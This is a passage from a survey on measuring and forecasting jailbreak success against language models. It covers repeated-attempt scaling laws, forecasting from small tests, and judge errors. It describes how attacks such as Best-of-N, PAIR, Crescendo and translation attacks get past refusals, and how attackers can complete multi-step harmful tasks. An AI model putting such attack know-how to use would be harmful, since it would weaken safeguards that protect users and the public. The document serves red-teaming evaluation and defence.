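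Errors in checking answers also accumulate over repeated attempts, which affects both attackers who automate the checking and researchers who measure the attack. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge that wrongly accepts 1% of failed answers would report success on about 39.5% of requests after 50 attempts at each, even if every answer was useless.

This limits some attackers much more than others. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), which introduced Anthropic's pair of input and output classifiers, argues that people without scientific training need reliable answers because they usually can't check scientific claims themselves. An expert can more easily reject wrong answers. Some results can be checked without any expertise. For example, anyone attacking Selvi's application could see whether it had answered "Secure".

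Jailbreaks can also make a model's answers worse. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) measures this loss as a share of the model's normal accuracy. The loss seems to be shrinking as models improve. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), Zhu, Wang and colleagues tested 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's models and found an average loss of 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5, but only 7.7% for the much more capable Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting. They advise developers not to count on this loss when arguing that a model is safe.

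### Tasks with many steps

Some harmful projects need many different answers. Suppose a project has ten steps, and each attempt at a step succeeds 10% of the time. If any failure sends the attacker back to the beginning, the chance of passing all ten steps in a row is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion. The attacker would need about 11 billion attempts on average, and 10,000 attempts would give roughly a one-in-a-million chance of finishing.

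If the attacker can keep each success and retry only the step that failed, each step takes ten attempts on average and the whole task takes 100. With 150 attempts, the attacker would complete the task more than nine times in ten.

Which case applies depends largely on whether the attacker can check each step before starting the next. An attacker who can't tell a correct answer from a plausible wrong one may not discover a mistake until the end. Even if each accepted answer has a 90% chance of being correct, all ten will be correct only 35% of the time.

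An AI agent working alone on a long task can be in a similar position, because one uncorrected mistake may ruin the whole task. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that agents have a constant chance of failing for each minute the work would take a human. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work would then have a 25% chance of completing two days' work. Ord has since concluded that the failure rate probably falls as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) objects that the data can't distinguish a falling failure rate from differences between tasks. Differences between requests caused Model B's success rate to fall during testing, because the easy requests dropped out first.

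Differences between steps work against an attacker who needs all of them. With retries at each step, the average total is

1/p₁ + 1/p₂ + … + 1/p₁₀,

so the hardest step can dominate. If nine steps succeed 10% of the time and one succeeds 0.1% of the time, the task takes 1,090 attempts on average, and the hard step accounts for 1,000 of them. If one essential step never succeeds, no number of attempts will complete the task, unless the attacker can get that answer elsewhere.

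Sharma and colleagues saw something like this when they invited outside testers to attack an early version of their classifiers. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more of work, no tester got answers to all ten harmful questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. No tester got more than six answers with a level of detail similar to the unprotected model's. That version refused many more requests than later ones, too many to be practical for a commercial service.

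A universal jailbreak is dangerous for a task like this because it raises the chance of success on many steps at once. Here too, the average success rate isn't enough to show whether an attacker can finish. Timm and colleagues called a jailbreak universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one field, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. If a jailbreak has a 75% chance of working on each attempt at any step, an attacker needs about 13 attempts on average to complete ten steps. But if it always works on three-quarters of requests and never on the rest, an attacker whose ten steps are a random selection of those requests has about a 6% chance of finishing, however many times they retry.

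## What law does the growth follow, and can it be forecast?

A developer can rarely test a model as many times as attackers will try it. Making 10,000 attempts at each of 159 requests produces 1.59 million answers, and a judge has to mark every one. Making 100 attempts at each request and calculating how successful 10,000 would be is far less work, but it requires a formula for how success grows with the number of attempts.

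ASR@N (attack success rate at N) is the share of requests on which at least one of N attempts succeeds, so the unbroken share is 1 − ASR@N. If each attempt on a single request succeeds with probability p, the chance that the request remains unbroken is (1 − p)^N. This falls exponentially, so every extra 100 attempts cut it by the same factor. Hughes and colleagues saw ASR@N grow much more slowly across a whole test set. Their results looked like a power law, in which each tenfold increase in attempts cuts the unbroken share by the same factor. They fitted the power law to −log(ASR@N), which almost equals the unbroken share once that share is small.

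### How exponentials add up to a power law

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) showed that both descriptions can be right. It reanalysed the Best-of-N Jailbreaking data and the results of the earlier *Large Language Monkeys* paper, in which small models attempted maths problems thousands of times. Each individual problem or request followed the exponential curve, and the power law appeared only when the results were averaged.

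This pattern comes from differences between requests. After N attempts at each request, those that have never succeeded are mostly those with a success probability below about 1/N per attempt, so the speed at which the unbroken share declines depends on how many requests are that hard. For example, suppose the share of requests with a success probability below x is √x. Then 10% of requests have a success probability below 1%, and 1% have one below 0.01%. The table compares this mixed set with a single request that has a 1% chance of success per attempt.

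| Attempts | Chance that the single request is unbroken | Share of the mixed set unbroken |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 36.6% | 8.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 2.8% |
| 10,000 | almost zero | 0.9% |

The first attempt at a request from the mixed set succeeds a third of the time on average, so the set looks far weaker than the single request. But after 1,000 attempts at each, only the mixed set still contains requests for which no attempt has succeeded.

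Schaeffer and colleagues proved more generally that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law with exponent b if and only if the density of success probabilities p near zero is proportional to p^(b−1). For small x, the share of requests with a success probability below x is then proportional to x^b. The square root in the example gives an exponent of 0.5, and success probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1 would give an exponent of 1.

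This result also explains why Meta's Llama 3 8B was an exception in the Best-of-N data, with attack success growing faster than any power law. The attack succeeded on every request within the budget, so there were no extremely hard requests to slow the growth of the average success rate.

Forecasting is difficult because the requests that determine the exponent are the ones a small test can't measure. A request with a 1-in-10,000 chance of success per attempt will show no success in 100 attempts 99% of the time, which makes it look the same as a request that can never succeed. Schaeffer and colleagues fit a smooth distribution of success probabilities to all the requests at once. The fit treats a request with no successes as one whose probability is too small to measure, so the distribution has to put the right number of requests in that range. On simulated data, this method recovered the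 exponent with about a tenth of the error of fitting a line to the growth curve.

### A forecast from 100 attempts

Feng and colleagues turned the same idea into a forecasting method. They assume that success probabilities across requests follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with density proportional to

p^(α−1) (1 − p)^(β−1).

The unbroken share after N attempts is the average of (1 − p)^N over this distribution. Multiplying the density by (1 − p)^N only raises the second exponent from β − 1 to β + N − 1, so the result is still a standard integral:

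1 − ASR@N = [Γ(α+β) / Γ(β)] × [Γ(β+N) / Γ(α+β+N)].

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For large N, adding α to its argument multiplies its value by about N^α, so the last ratio is close to N^(−α). Writing C for the first ratio, which doesn't depend on N, gives

1 − ASR@N ≈ C × N^(−α).

The exponent α describes how many requests are very hard. A small α means that many are, so success grows slowly. Feng and colleagues' fitted values ranged from 0.15 to 1.44 in the cases where the Beta distribution suited the data. At 0.15, making ten times as many attempts leaves 71% of the unbroken requests still unbroken, and at 1.44 it leaves about 4%. (One sentence in their paper associates a small α with rapid growth, but their formula implies the opposite.)

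A tester who has already measured ASR@n at a small budget n can avoid estimating C. Dividing the formula for N attempts by the formula for n cancels it, leaving what Feng and colleagues call the anchored estimator:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α.

Suppose 100 attempts at each request break 40% of the requests, and the fitted α is 0.4. For 10,000 attempts, n/N is 100/10,000, or 0.01, and 0.01^0.4 is about 0.16. The unbroken share falls from 60% to 0.6 × 0.16, or about 9.5%, so the forecast is that 10,000 attempts at each request will break about 90% of them. If every request were equally hard to break, practically all of them would be broken well before 10,000 attempts.

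Errors in α have a fairly small effect on the forecast. The predicted success rate would be 85% if the true value were 0.3, and 94% if it were 0.5. Errors in α have a much larger effect on the number of attempts needed to break a given share of requests. With the same starting point, reaching 95% takes about 50,000 attempts if α is 0.4, but 14,400 if it is 0.5 and nearly 400,000 if it is 0.3. A developer therefore needs a much better estimate of α to predict how many attempts it would take to break 95% of these requests than to predict the success rate after a fixed number of attempts.

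### How accurate was it?

Feng and colleagues tested the method on 159 HarmBench requests, using three automated attacks, two models (Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini) and two judges. For each of the 12 combinations, they made 10,000 attempts at every request, enough to measure ASR@1000 well. They then forecast ASR@1000 from a random sample of 100 of those attempts.

The average error was 1.66 percentage points. The introduction to the February 2026 version gives 1.25, but the abstract gives 1.66, which matches the average of the 12 errors in the results. A simpler method, which puts each request's observed success rate into the retry formula, was off by 12.04 points. It treats any request with no success in 100 attempts as permanently safe, so it badly underestimates the chance of success within 1,000 attempts.

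An error of 1.66 percentage points is impressive, but it slightly overstates the method's accuracy because eight of the 12 true values were above 90%, which leaves little room for a large error. In one of those cases, the true rate was 98.7% and the forecast was 96.4%. The difference is only 2.3 points, but the forecast share of unbroken requests (3.6%) was almost three times the true share (1.3%).

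The forecasts were also too low in nine of the 12 cases and too high in two. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this bias and leave its cause for future work. Low forecasts are worse for a defender than high ones, because the model will turn out weaker than expected.

The Beta distribution itself passed a statistical check in nine combinations. Where it did badly, the likely reason was too many requests that almost always or almost never succeeded. A more basic problem is that, under a Beta distribution, every request falls eventually. If a share π of requests can never succeed, because a filter reliably blocks them for instance, the formula becomes

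ASR@N ≈ (1 − π) × (1 − C × N^(−α)),

and success levels off at 1 − π. In the worked example, a forecast of 90% would be impossible if 30% of the requests were truly unbreakable. A hundred attempts at each request may not be enough to find out.

Feng and colleagues simulated ways to divide 10,000 attempts among requests and found that about ten attempts at each of 1,000 requests gave the most precise estimate of α. Most test sets have far fewer than 1,000 requests, so the only option is to make more attempts at each one.

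### When the weaker attack wins

When two attacks have different exponents, the one that succeeds more often can change as the number of attempts grows. ADV-LLM, a model trained to write text that is added to a request, did better than random changes of letters and capitals on a single attempt at GPT-4.1-mini, with success rates of about 27% and 15% according to the fitted distributions. But the exponent α was 0.16 for ADV-LLM and 0.37 for the random changes, which overtook it at 15 attempts. By 1,000 attempts, the random changes had succeeded on 92.6% of requests and ADV-LLM on 75.2%.

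ADV-LLM seems to have worked well on some requests and hardly at all on others, so further attempts added little. Zhang and colleagues' two defences switched rank in much the same way.

### A change to exponential growth

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, argue that a strong enough attack changes the law itself. They tested Llama and OLMo models with and without "prompt injection", by which they mean adversarial text added to the attacker's own request, and not instructions hidden in a web page or file. Without the added text, or when it was weak, the unbroken share fell as a power law. When it was strong, the decline gained an exponential factor:

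1 − ASR@N ≈ C × N^(−ν) × e^(−μN).

The new parameter μ describes the safest requests. If some requests are arbitrarily close to perfectly safe, μ is zero and the formula is an ordinary power law with exponent ν. If every request has some minimum chance of success on each attempt, μ is positive and that minimum is 1 − e^(−μ), or about 1% when μ is 0.01.

Even a low minimum has a large effect over many attempts. With ν = 0.4, μ = 0.01 and C = 1, the power law alone would leave 16% of requests unbroken after 100 attempts, and the exponential factor reduces this to 6%. After 1,000 attempts, the power law alone would leave 6% unbroken, and the exponential factor reduces this to about three in a million.

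Whether the change happens seems to depend on how strong the attack is relative to the model. Halder and colleagues found that under attack, growth departed well away from a power law for Llama 3.2 3B but stayed close to one for a stronger model that they call GPT-Turbo-4.5. They reproduce both kinds of growth in a simplified mathematical model from the physics of disordered magnets, in which the added text pulls answers towards unsafe regions. Some requests remain almost perfectly safe when the pull is weak, but none do when it is strong.

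### No fixed exponent

In *Escaping Alignment* (2026), Marco Biroli disputes both laws. Biroli finds that the exponent keeps rising with the number of attempts, and argues that the exponential regime can be a side effect of a small test set.

The first claim depends on a different assumption about hard requests. Biroli gives each request a difficulty

E = −ln(average success probability),

so a 1% chance has a difficulty of 4.6 and a 0.01% chance has a difficulty of 9.2. Across requests, E follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Extremely hard requests are rarer under a bell curve than under Feng and colleagues' Beta distribution. As attempts accumulate, an attacker therefore meets fewer hard requests than the power law predicts, and the unbroken share falls faster and faster.

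Biroli found that the exponent for Qwen 2.5 7B rose from 0.33 at 30 attempts to 0.49 at 100, 0.63 at 300, 0.74 at 1,000 and 0.89 at 3,000. In a true power law, it would be constant. Someone who measured 0.49 at 100 attempts and assumed it was constant would expect 19% of the requests remaining at that point to survive to 3,000. Because the exponent rises, only about 10% do. The rising exponent could also explain why Feng and colleagues' forecasts of success tended to be too low.

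The second claim follows from arithmetic. The unbroken share of 400 requests is an average of 400 exponential curves. After enough attempts only the hardest request contributes much, and the share shrinks as

(1 − p_min)^N / 400,

where p_min is that request's success probability. Any finite test set must end this way, whatever the law for requests in general. When Biroli took random subsets of the requests, the change to exponential decline came later in larger subsets, as this explanation predicts.

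The choice of judge also affects when exponential growth begins. Biroli had two automated judges mark the same answers from Qwen 2.5 3B. With the more lenient one, Granite Guardian, the exponential regime began at about 100 attempts. With the stricter HarmBench classifier, Biroli's model puts it at about 20,000, beyond the end of the experiment. Biroli also checked a sample of answers by hand and found that, on the 20 hardest requests, only two of 97 answers that Granite alone had flagged were harmful. With false alarms like these, attacks will appear to succeed exponentially even on a request that the model always refuses.

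Halder and colleagues may still be right about strong attacks. Biroli's experiments used random alterations, and the theory doesn't cover attacks that improve a text step by step, including both methods Halder and colleagues used. Well-chosen text could raise the minimum chance of success for every request. Repeating their experiment with many more requests could test this. If the exponential decline started later, the small test set probably caused it in the original experiment. If it started at the same point, the minimum is probably real.

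Under either account, attackers who make many more attempts than the tester will succeed more often than a fixed power law predicts. Forecasting too much success is mainly a risk when some requests are unbreakable.

### Wordings and samples as separate budgets

Most studies count attempts without distinguishing a new wording from another answer to an old one. Biroli gives the attacker two budgets: N altered wordings of each request, and M sampled answers to each wording. If a wording succeeds with probability p_w on each answer, one wording fails completely with probability (1 − p_w)^M, and the success rate is

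ASR@(N, M) = average over requests of { 1 − [average over wordings of (1 − p_w)^M]^N }.

Suppose a tenth of the wordings of a request succeed half the time and the rest never succeed. The table shows three ways to use ten attempts.

| Wordings | Answers per wording | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 40% |
| 5 | 2 | 32% |
| 1 | 10 | 10% |

As with the earlier set of 1,000 wordings, an attacker who picks wordings at random does best by trying a new one each time, unless all are equally good.

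To model those differences, Biroli borrows from the physics of glass and treats a refusal as a barrier that an answer gets over by chance. The success probability of a wording is

p_w = e^(−(A + h/T)),

capped at 1, where A is a barrier that belongs to the request, h is an extra barrier that varies randomly between wordings, and T is the sampling temperature. Five numbers describe how these barriers vary across a whole test set. For budgets of up to 100 wordings and 100 answers, the five numbers reproduced the measured success rates with an average error of 3.6 percentage points. Fitting each of the 400 requests separately takes 800 numbers and gave an error of 3.4.

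### From 100 wordings to 10,000

In the more demanding test, Biroli fitted the five numbers to results from 100 wordings of each request, then predicted the unbroken share in a separate run with up to 10,000 wordings. Biroli also fitted Feng and colleagues' Beta distribution to results from 100 wordings. In the table, an entry of 1.2 means the forecast was typically off by a factor of 1.2, in either direction.

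| Model and judge | Biroli's model | Feng and colleagues' Beta model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B, Granite | 1.22 | 1.64 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, HarmBench | 1.04 | 1.55 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, both must agree | 1.05 | 1.25 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Granite | 1.23 | 1.94 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, HarmBench | 1.07 | 1.72 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, both must agree | 1.05 | 1.40 |

Biroli's model outperformed the alternatives in every comparison. It also did better when Biroli fitted it to half the requests and used it to predict the other half, so its advantage isn't just from overfitting.

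The forecast, however, required more sampling than the large test. Biroli sampled 300 answers to each of 100 wordings of 400 requests, or 12 million answers in total, while the run with 10,000 wordings needed only 4 million. The experiment is good evidence about the shape of the curve, but a developer would have saved money by running the large test instead. Feng and colleagues' original experiment, which forecast 1,000 attempts from 100, is closer to what a tester needs.

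The choice of formula also matters less for short forecasts. On the 3B model, the two methods were about equally accurate up to 300 wordings. The choice also made little difference when many requests were never broken. In another test with 200 HarmBench requests, 86 were never broken in 1,950 attempts according to the stricter judge, and 135 when both judges had to agree. Every method forecast the unbroken share in this test to within about 10%. These results may be more relevant to well-defended commercial systems than those in the table, where nearly every request was broken.

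Biroli tested only small, open models with at most 9 billion parameters. Most of the experiments added random noise directly to the model's internal representation of the prompt, which a customer of a commercial service can't do. Biroli chose the amount of noise so that a typical request succeeded on 1 to 5% of attempts. A smaller experiment with random character changes supported the same general form of the growth law, but with different numbers. Nobody has yet shown that the law holds for a system where a typical attempt succeeds once in 100,000.

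### Forecasting the worst wording

The forecasts so far predict the share of requests that will get past a model's refusals. A developer may instead want to know how likely the model is to comply with the most effective wording that users will eventually submit. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict this from a much smaller set of wordings.

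They start from the *elicitation probability*, the chance that one particular wording produces the harmful behaviour when a model answers it. Most wordings in a test may never produce it in a single answer, but some will have a chance of one in a million and others one in a thousand. Jones and colleagues look only at the ten highest values and extrapolate from those. Statistical theory about extreme values suggests how the highest ones should grow. If Q(n) is the value that one wording in n exceeds, then

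−log Q(n) ≈ C × n^(−c),

where the tester estimates C and c from the ten highest values.

For instance, suppose one wording in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10^-6, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10^-4. The exponent shrinks from 6 to 4, so each tenfold increase in wordings multiplies it by two-thirds. The exponent would then be 2.67 for one wording in 10,000, a probability of about 0.2%, and 1.78 for one in 100,000, a probability of about 1.7%. A tester whose worst wording so far had a probability of one in 10,000 could therefore expect 100,000 wordings to include one that works about once in 60 attempts.

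The experiments used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the versions of both from before their safety training, all of which are now long out of date. For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, another model wrote 100,000 differently worded requests for instructions. In most experiments, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability of one specific harmful answer directly from the model's token probabilities. This let them measure probabilities far too small to find by sampling, but it didn't measure the total probability of all useful answers.

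They forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 wordings from samples of 100 to 1,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 wordings to forecast misuse across 90,000. The average error across all the settings was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large.

The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the wordings instead of just the most dangerous ones, underestimated it in 72%. A forecast accurate only to within a factor of ten could still warn a developer that a model with a clean test record will probably fail once it has many users.

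### Attackers who change their methods

All these forecasts assume that future attempts will resemble the tested ones. Jones and colleagues draw their test and "deployment" wordings from the same source, and say they consider only attackers who do not adapt. Feng and colleagues describe their fitted numbers as specific to the set of requests, attack, model and judge they used, so the numbers may change if any of those do.

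In their own results against GPT-4.1-mini, the forecast for ADV-LLM at 1,000 attempts was 74.3%, less than one point from the true value. An attacker who used random text changes instead would have broken 92.6% of the requests with the same number of attempts. A developer who relied on the ADV-LLM forecast would therefore have underestimated what an attacker could do by 18 points.

A different mix of requests can have a similar effect. When Biroli grouped the HarmBench requests by type of harm, average difficulty under the lenient judge ranged from 2.6 to 3.8, or success probabilities of about 7% to 2%. A forecast based mostly on easy types of request would be too pessimistic about the hard ones.

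Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran come closer to modelling attackers who learn as they go. They measured effort in computation instead of attempts for four kinds of attack, including some that repeatedly refine a wording. They fitted each kind with a curve that rises quickly and then levels off. A developer can use such a curve to estimate how far a known method will get with more computing power, but not to predict when someone will find a better one.

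## What does a reported attack success rate measure, and how certain is it?

These forecasts all start from a measured attack success rate, but researchers use that term for several different quantities. Suppose a tester makes four attempts at each of five requests, with these results.

| Request | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 | Attempt 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | success | success | success | success |
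| B | success | fail | success | fail |
| C | fail | fail | fail | success |
| D | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| E | fail | fail | fail | fail |

A paper could report any of four numbers from this table as its attack success rate.

| What the rate counts | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that succeed | 7 of 20 | 35% |
| Requests broken on the first attempt | 2 of 5 | 40% |
| Requests broken on at least one of four attempts (ASR@4) | 3 of 5 | 60% |
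| Requests broken on all four attempts | 1 of 5 | 20% |

The share of attempts and the first-attempt rate both estimate how often a single attempt works. Using one of the other three columns in place of the first would have given a rate of 20%, 40% or 40%, and the average over all four is 35%. Either rate applies when an attacker gets one chance, such as when someone hides an instruction in an email that an AI agent will read once.

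ASR@k, with k set to the attack budget, is the relevant number for an attacker who needs one success and can keep trying. The share of requests broken on all k attempts matters more for an attacker who needs reliability, perhaps to sell a jailbreak or build it into a program that runs unattended. If each attempt at a request succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that all k succeed is p^k. With p at 50%, an attacker who makes ten attempts is almost certain to succeed at least once but has a 0.1% chance of succeeding every time.

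The tester's stopping rule can also change the result. Testers often save money by moving to the next request as soon as one attempt succeeds. In the example, stopping this way would leave only 14 attempts, three of them successful. ASR@4 would still be 60%, but the share of successful attempts would drop from 35% to 21%, because most of the attempts would now be at the harder requests.

The four columns could also stand for four jailbreak techniques, each tried once on every request. For 60% of the requests, at least one technique works, but the best single technique works on only 40%. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) identifies two papers that use the label "Top-1" for these two numbers.

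### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for a meaningful comparison of attack success rates. The rates must estimate comparable quantities, which they call conceptual coherence, and the tests must measure those quantities accurately, which they call measurement validity. Comparing a new drug's two-year survival rate with an old drug's three-year rate, for example, would fail the first condition.

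One published comparison of jailbreaks gave the attacks different numbers of attempts. It reported that Generation Exploitation succeeded on 89% of requests to Llama 2 13B, while an older attack, GCG, succeeded on 31%. But Generation Exploitation had 392 answers to choose from for each request (eight at each of 49 sampling settings), and GCG had one. With 392 independent attempts, an attack that has a 1% chance of success on each attempt will succeed at least once 98% of the time.

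Chouldechova and colleagues then collected 49 answers to each of 100 requests at every sampling setting. About 20% of individual answers succeeded at every setting except the highest temperatures. But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 answers rose with temperature. Many requests became less likely to succeed on any one attempt, but more of them had at least a small chance, and repeated attempts raise the chance of at least one success.

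Repeating an unaltered request can be a strong attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each, at a temperature of 2.0, and at least one attempt succeeded for 83% of the requests. An earlier study gave 17 jailbreak methods about 50 attempts per request on the same model, and the best method succeeded on 88% of requests. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different judges. Still, anyone proposing a new attack should show that it beats the same number of unaltered attempts.

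Nguyen and colleagues reversed the ranking of two attacks on Vicuna 7B, a small open model, by changing the number and arrangement of attempts. At first, DeepInception, which places the request inside a fictional story, got one answer per request and succeeded on 32% of requests. A method that repeatedly rewrites the request got up to 25 answers per request, from five separate searches, and succeeded on 64%. When the researchers allowed each attack five answers per request, DeepInception succeeded on 66% and the rewriting method on 16%. The rewriting method also went from five starting points to one, so the experiment can't show how much of the drop in its success rate came from having fewer answers.

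A success rate may also be high because the model had little reason to refuse the requests. The study of 17 jailbreaks reported success rates above 80% for GPT-4 on "harmful" requests about political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests from this category. Only one would clearly break OpenAI's policy if the model complied, seven were borderline, and two were clearly allowed. Several asked only whether the model could do something, so a simple "yes" might count as a successful attack.

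Comparisons between types of harm have a related problem. If a model complies with more requests about hacking than about hate speech, its safeguards against hacking may be weaker, or the hacking requests may be milder. Test sets rarely adjust for such differences in severity.

### How the judge changes the result

Nguyen and colleagues scored eight attacks with three judges, using 50 requests on each of three small models. The judges disagreed most about an attack that translates requests into languages with little training data.

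| Judge | What counts as a success | Requests broken, translation attack |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | The answer contains no phrase from a list of refusals | 96.0% |
| Fine-tuned classifier | The classifier gives the answer a risk score above 0.5 | 62.7% |
| Qwen3 30B with written criteria | The answer isn't a refusal, and is specific and convincing enough | 2.7% |

Translation had the highest success rate of the eight attacks when keyword matching scored the answers and the lowest when Qwen3 did. The researchers read the 50 Vicuna answers that a scoring model had rated most harmful and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English, answers that contain no refusal but don't help the attacker.

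The judges differed in more than strictness. The classifier found no successes for DeepInception, while Qwen3 found them on 37.3% of requests. Nguyen and colleagues had no independent labels to check the judges against, so their results don't show which judge is right.

The choice of judge also made a large difference in the earlier test of plain repetition on Llama 2 7B. Qwen3, the strict judge, found successes on half of the requests, the classifier on 80%, and keyword matching on all of them. Some of the answers counted as successes were incoherent text containing words from the request.

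### False successes accumulate

Every extra attempt also gives the judge another chance to mistake a harmless answer for a successful attack. If the judge does this for 1% of harmless answers, the rate Nguyen and colleagues assumed in their calculation, and its errors are independent, the share of requests with at least one false success rises from 39.5% after 50 answers to 63% after 100. With 10,000 answers per request, as in the largest Best-of-N tests, an error rate of one in 10,000 would also produce a false success on about 63% of requests.

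By the same arithmetic, a false-positive rate of 0.7% could account for Qwen3's entire 50% result in the repetition test. That is unlikely, because the researchers' informal reading of the answers gave about 42%.

In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) ran five attacks on four open models and had people label 6,642 answers that an automated judge had flagged as harmful. The people agreed that 1,437 of them, or 22%, were harmful. (One sentence in the paper swaps this percentage with the 78% that were harmless.) Even the human labels don't show whether an answer would be useful to an attacker, because people judged whether the model was trying to comply, not whether its instructions would work.

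A judge's *precision* is the share of the answers it flags that really are harmful. Schwinn and colleagues multiplied each attack's success rate by the judge's precision to correct for false alarms. In one comparison, this moved the Best-of-N attack from the highest success rate to the lowest.

That correction may be too large if a request has several flagged answers. If the judge's precision is 20%, a single flagged answer has a 20% chance of being a real success, but ten have an 89% chance of including at least one, provided the judge's errors are independent. Schwinn and colleagues therefore recommend collecting several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first.

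Four other judges did only slightly better than chance, on average, on a balanced selection of the labelled answers. This selection was harder than usual because one judge had already flagged every answer in it, rightly or wrongly, which left out the many plain refusals that are easy to mark correctly. But ASR@k depends on these difficult answers, because one flagged answer is enough to count a request as broken. Using several judges didn't solve the problem, as sometimes almost all of them agreed and were still wrong.

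### Errors that differ between models

A judge can make two equally safe models look different. If a is the true success rate, h is the share of real successes that the judge catches, and f is the share of failures that it wrongly flags, then for single attempts

measured rate = h × a + f × (1 − a).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models both have a true attack success rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the measured rates are 46% and 60%. For the first model, the judge catches 76% of successful attacks and wrongly flags 16% of failed ones. For the second, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%. Reporting the judge's overall accuracy would not reveal this difference in errors. Chouldechova and colleagues also cite a real case in which judges often mistook a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models.

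False alarms matter most when real successes are rare. If the true rate is 0.1% and the judge catches every success but wrongly flags 1% of failures, the measured rate will be 1.1%, and ten in eleven reported successes will be false. A well-defended model produces few flagged answers, so the practical solution is to have a person read them all.

A judge's accuracy also depends on the type of attack. In *When Scanners Lie* (2026), judge accuracy on one group of jailbreaks ranged from 65.7% for a static check to 92.3% for the model Grok 4.1. A majority vote scored 85.7%, so adding weaker judges to the best one lowered accuracy. The paper calculates a margin for judge error for each type of attack and finds that it hardly depends on the model under attack. Schwinn and colleagues found that it did depend on the model, so a tester can't safely assume a margin measured on one model applies to another.

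### Ten verdicts instead of one

A language model used as a judge doesn't always give the same verdict on the same answer, as Larsen's check of identical answers showed. *The Great Pretender*, by the Qualcomm researchers Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), counted an attack as successful only if the judge returned a harmful verdict ten times out of ten. This lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points, compared with using a single verdict, in all 11 combinations of attack, model and judge tested. For PAIR, an attack in which one model refines prompts for use against another, the rate fell from 96% to 80%. The ranking of the attacks by success rate stayed the same.

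When Monteuuis and colleagues set the judge's temperature to zero, ten verdicts gave exactly the same rate as one, so the whole drop came from randomness in the judge. They present the repeated judging as a test of whether a jailbreak works consistently, but it doesn't measure how often the jailbreak would work if sent to the model again. To measure that, a tester has to collect new answers, as in the all-four-attempts row of the invented example.

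Requiring ten identical verdicts is also very strict. An answer that the judge flags 90% of the time will count as a successful attack only 35% of the time. Under this rule, raising the judge's temperature from zero to 1 cut the measured success rate of the Crescendo attack from 86% to 32%, although the attack was no weaker. A majority vote would treat borderline answers more fairly. Setting the judge's temperature to zero would take even less compute, but the judge would then repeat any mistakes it makes.

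### What 300 failed attempts can show

Even with a perfect judge, a measured rate is only an estimate. Suppose a tester makes 300 independent attempts and all of them fail. If each attempt has a probability p of success, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^300, which is about 5% when p is 1%. The tester can therefore rule out rates above 1% with 95% confidence, but can't rule out a rate just below it. For n failed attempts, the upper bound is the solution of

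(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which is p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The 95% describes how reliable the method is. If the true rate were above 1%, fewer than one such test in 20 would have no successes. It doesn't mean that there is a 95% probability that this model's rate is below 1%.

| Attempts, all failed | 95% upper bound per attempt | Chance of success within 100 attempts at that bound |
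|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1.0% |

The hypothetical promise about Selvi's application was that an attacker would have at most a 1% chance of getting a false "Secure" within 100 attempts. Supporting that promise would take about 30,000 failed attempts. Even then, the evidence would cover only the wordings tested, but the promise covers any wording the attacker chooses.

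Drug safety specialists use the same "rule of three" for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* says that regulators require the rule and that it has been in the medical literature since 1975. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that a reader should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects. For attack tests, the equivalent question is how many successes the judge misses. If the judge catches only 80% of successful attacks, the upper bound rises from 3/n to 3.75/n.

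### Exact intervals

Most results for language models still come without error bars, according to *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for calculating them. When researchers do include one for an observed rate r, it is usually

r ± 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n).

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) points out that this error bar has zero width when there are no successes. With only a few successes, it can extend below zero.

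An exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) interval avoids both problems. The upper end of a 95% interval is the true success rate at which a test would produce the observed number of successes or fewer 2.5% of the time. The lower end is the rate at which a test would produce that number or more 2.5% of the time.

| Successes in 300 attempts | Observed rate | Usual 95% error bar | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
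| 0 | 0% | 0% to 0% | 0% to 1.2% |
| 1 | 0.3% | −0.3% to 1.0% | 0.01% to 1.8% |
| 3 | 1% | −0.1% to 2.1% | 0.2% to 2.9% |
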